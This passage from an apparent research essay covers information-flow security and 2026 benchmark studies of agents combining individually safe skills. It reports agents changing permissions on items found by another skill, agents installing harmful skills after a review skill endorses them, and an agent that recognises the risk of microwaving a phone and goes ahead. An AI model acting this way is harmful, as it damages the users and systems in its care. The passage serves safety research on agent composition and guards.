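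$$L = H_1 \oplus H_2 \oplus R$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits it joins is 1, and 0 otherwise. The device also sends $R$ to a confidential output. Because $R$ is random, $L$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the inputs are, and the public learns nothing. Now an engineer connects the output that carries $R$ to the input for $H_2$:

$$L = H_1 \oplus R \oplus R = H_1$$

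The device now publishes the first secret bit. But the new wire connects a confidential output to a confidential input, so it would pass a check of that connection alone.

Feedback loops cause the problem. In *How and why feedback composition fails*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) proved that feedback is the only kind of connection that can break generalized noninterference, a form of noninterference that covers systems with unpredictable behaviour. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* found that a wider family of properties generally survives when systems run side by side or in a one-way chain, but not when they feed back into each other. Hierarchies usually contain such a loop, because a manager usually looks at the result of one skill before choosing the next.

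In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed that running two systems in parallel can violate a security condition that each system satisfies on its own. Several practical security tools enforce this condition.

Some properties do survive feedback. One is restrictiveness. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) described it as a property that a system has if all its connected parts have it. Another is separability, which requires confidential and public activity to be independent. McLean points out that this suits only systems in which public events never affect confidential ones. Designers can therefore choose a property that survives composition, much as control engineers choose a common safe set, but they may have to give up useful connections.

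Adding history to the state cannot capture noninterference exactly. Mantel (2002) explains in *On the Composition of Secure Systems* that information-flow properties belong to sets of runs, not to single runs. Suppose the office agent answers a supplier's question with "yes" if the finance director earns more than 100,000 and "no" otherwise. A complete log of a run that ends in "yes" may look innocent. To find the leak, an investigator must know what the agent would have answered if the salary had been lower, and no list of forbidden state-action pairs can express that comparison. The one-bit rule stops this leak only because it blocks every outside email after the agent reads the file, including the harmless ones.

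### How often safe skills make a risky pair

For language-model agents, a skill is usually a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that the agent loads when a task needs it. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) cite a recent proof by Spera that agents which cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may reach it together. The proof does not establish how often this happens with real skills, so they examined 1,520 skills from a public registry to find out.

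Researchers recorded which of eight capabilities each skill had, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and listed ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities. The 651 skills that were safe on their own by this standard form 211,575 pairs, and 22% of those pairs had a forbidden combination.

That figure measures only whether the capabilities needed for harm were present. A human auditor checked 200 of the matches. After weighting for how common each combination was, Wang and colleagues estimated that 18% of matches were real risks (95% confidence interval: 11% to 27%). The most common combination, file reading with network access, appeared in 72% of the flagged pairs, but the auditor judged only 2 of the 20 sampled examples to be real risks.

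With a further assumption about how matches overlap, they estimate that about 4% of all pairs are risky. At that rate, an agent with ten randomly chosen safe skills, which form 45 pairs, would have about two risky pairs. The estimate is rough because it depends on one auditor who had already seen two language models' verdicts.

### Skills tested alone and together

A risky pair of skills does no harm until an agent uses it. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCR-Bench, a benchmark that tests what agents do with such pairs. In its main test, one skill can only find things, such as files or devices, and the other can act on them, for example by changing access permissions. The prompt describes an ordinary task and does not tell the agent to combine the skills in a harmful way. Xie and colleagues ran each of 150 cases five times under each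 condition in a simulated environment. They counted a trial as harmful only if the agent acted on the same item the first skill had found.

| Model | Harm with acting skill alone | Harm with both skills |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5% | 91.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.7% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.6% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.7% | 26.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.3% | 25.5% |
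| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% |

With the searching skill alone, no model caused any harm. But the scoring partly explains the low figures for single skills, because a trial counts as harmful only if the agent both finds an item and acts on it. The differences between models are more informative. The same pairs of skills led to harm in more than nine trials out of ten with one model and in none with another. This fits Leveson's principle that safety is a property of the system, since only the model combining the skills differed. When the prompt told the models to use both skills, the average rate of harm rose only to 35.9%, so they combined the skills harmfully almost as often without being told to.

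Two further tests measured how the output of one skill affects a later decision. In the first, five models each made 401 decisions about whether to install a harmful skill. On average they installed it 1% of the time, but 84% of the time after a review skill had endorsed it. In the second, ten models considered 118 risky requests in areas such as finance and privacy. They approved 15.7% of the requests when the surrounding text was unrelated, and 34.0% after an earlier skill had given favourable but non-binding advice.

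A description of a related task is enough to explain more than half of the increase in approvals in the second result, which Xie and colleagues present as another effect of combining skills. When the models saw only that description, with no advice from an earlier skill, they approved 27.0% of the requests. In a subset of 52 cases, they approved 35% of requests after a related task description but only 18% after an earlier skill had reported plain findings. The wording of the context seems to matter more than whether another skill produced it.

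### When the request itself is harmful

Skills can also make an agent more capable of carrying out a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues gave five models harmless skills and tested them on three benchmarks covering online tools, computer tasks and simulated housework. With up to three skills per request, the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks rose by 10.3 percentage points on average. On harmful requests, the share of runs with an unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points.

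Zhang and colleagues found that 50 of 151 previously safe runs became unsafe with skills, while 11 of 165 unsafe runs became safe. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent never completed the harmful task, so a benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have missed them. The content of the skills also mattered. Agents acted unsafely in 53.4% of runs with skills matched to the request, 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 39.1% with unrelated text of the same length. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of combining skills, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the same skills one at a time.

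By contrast, a control experiment by Wang and colleagues found that models complied with a harmful request less often when skills were installed. They put one explicitly harmful request to six models, three times each, and varied only the installed skills. The models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills, 11 with a pair that had the relevant capabilities, and 12 with an unrelated pair. The two studies' results may differ because Wang and colleagues' models only had to write a response, whereas Zhang and colleagues' agents had to carry out tasks, where instructions help. Wang and colleagues' request also spelled out the harmful action, so the skills had little to add. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about ordinary requests that become harmful only when an agent combines two skills.

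Zhang and colleagues also tested a guard that checks each tool call before it runs. It reduced the share of runs with an unsafe action by 23.8 to 46.2 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents still did better on ordinary tasks than they had without skills. The measure counts runs in which an action breaks a safety rule by itself, which is the kind of harm that checks on single actions catch best. A guard would need access to the agent's history to stop the salary leak.

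Many skills are unsafe on their own. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 risky skills, one at a time. Even the safest combinations of model and agent software acted unsafely in about 17% of cases.

### How subagents differ from trained skills

In all these experiments, a single agent held the skills in one shared context. Xie and colleagues cite a study by Ahad and colleagues (2026) in which individually harmless subtasks combined into a plan that violated policy. A direct test of delegation would compare the number of leaks when one model does the same ordinary tasks as a single agent, as an orchestrator whose subagents see only their own subtasks, and as an orchestrator with a shared record of which files its subagents have opened.

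A subagent that doesn't know where its figures came from is in much the same position as a trained worker that cannot observe $h$, except that the subagent can ask. If the orchestrator truthfully answers that the figures are salaries, the subagent can refuse to send them, even if nobody wrote a rule against it. A trained motor skill can refuse like this only if its designers gave it the right input and a way to stop.

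Asking the orchestrator helps only if it has the answer and passes it on. More context can also mislead a subagent, as the review skill's endorsement misled the models in SCR-Bench. An agent may also recognize a danger and go ahead anyway. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the household agent recognized the risk of microwaving the phone and then turned the microwave on. Liu and colleagues list failure to act on a recognized risk as one of three recurring patterns.

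Language-model skills are also harder to test than trained ones. A trained skill, once frozen, always follows the same policy in the same state, so engineers can test it across its start set and rely on the results later. An agent's behaviour depends on all the text in its context, including the instructions and outputs of other skills, so loading a second skill can change how the agent carries out the first. Lin and Brown's proof requires each skill to behave the same way in a sequence as it does alone, which nobody can assume when several skills share a context.

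Separate contexts can solve part of this problem. If the payroll subagent reads the salary file and tells the orchestrator only that the payroll is complete, the file's contents never reach the subagent that emails suppliers. A single agent with both permissions could leak them. The separation works only if something checks what the payroll subagent sends back. Brewer and Nash allow a similar exception for sanitized information, which anyone may read because it no longer reveals which company it came from.
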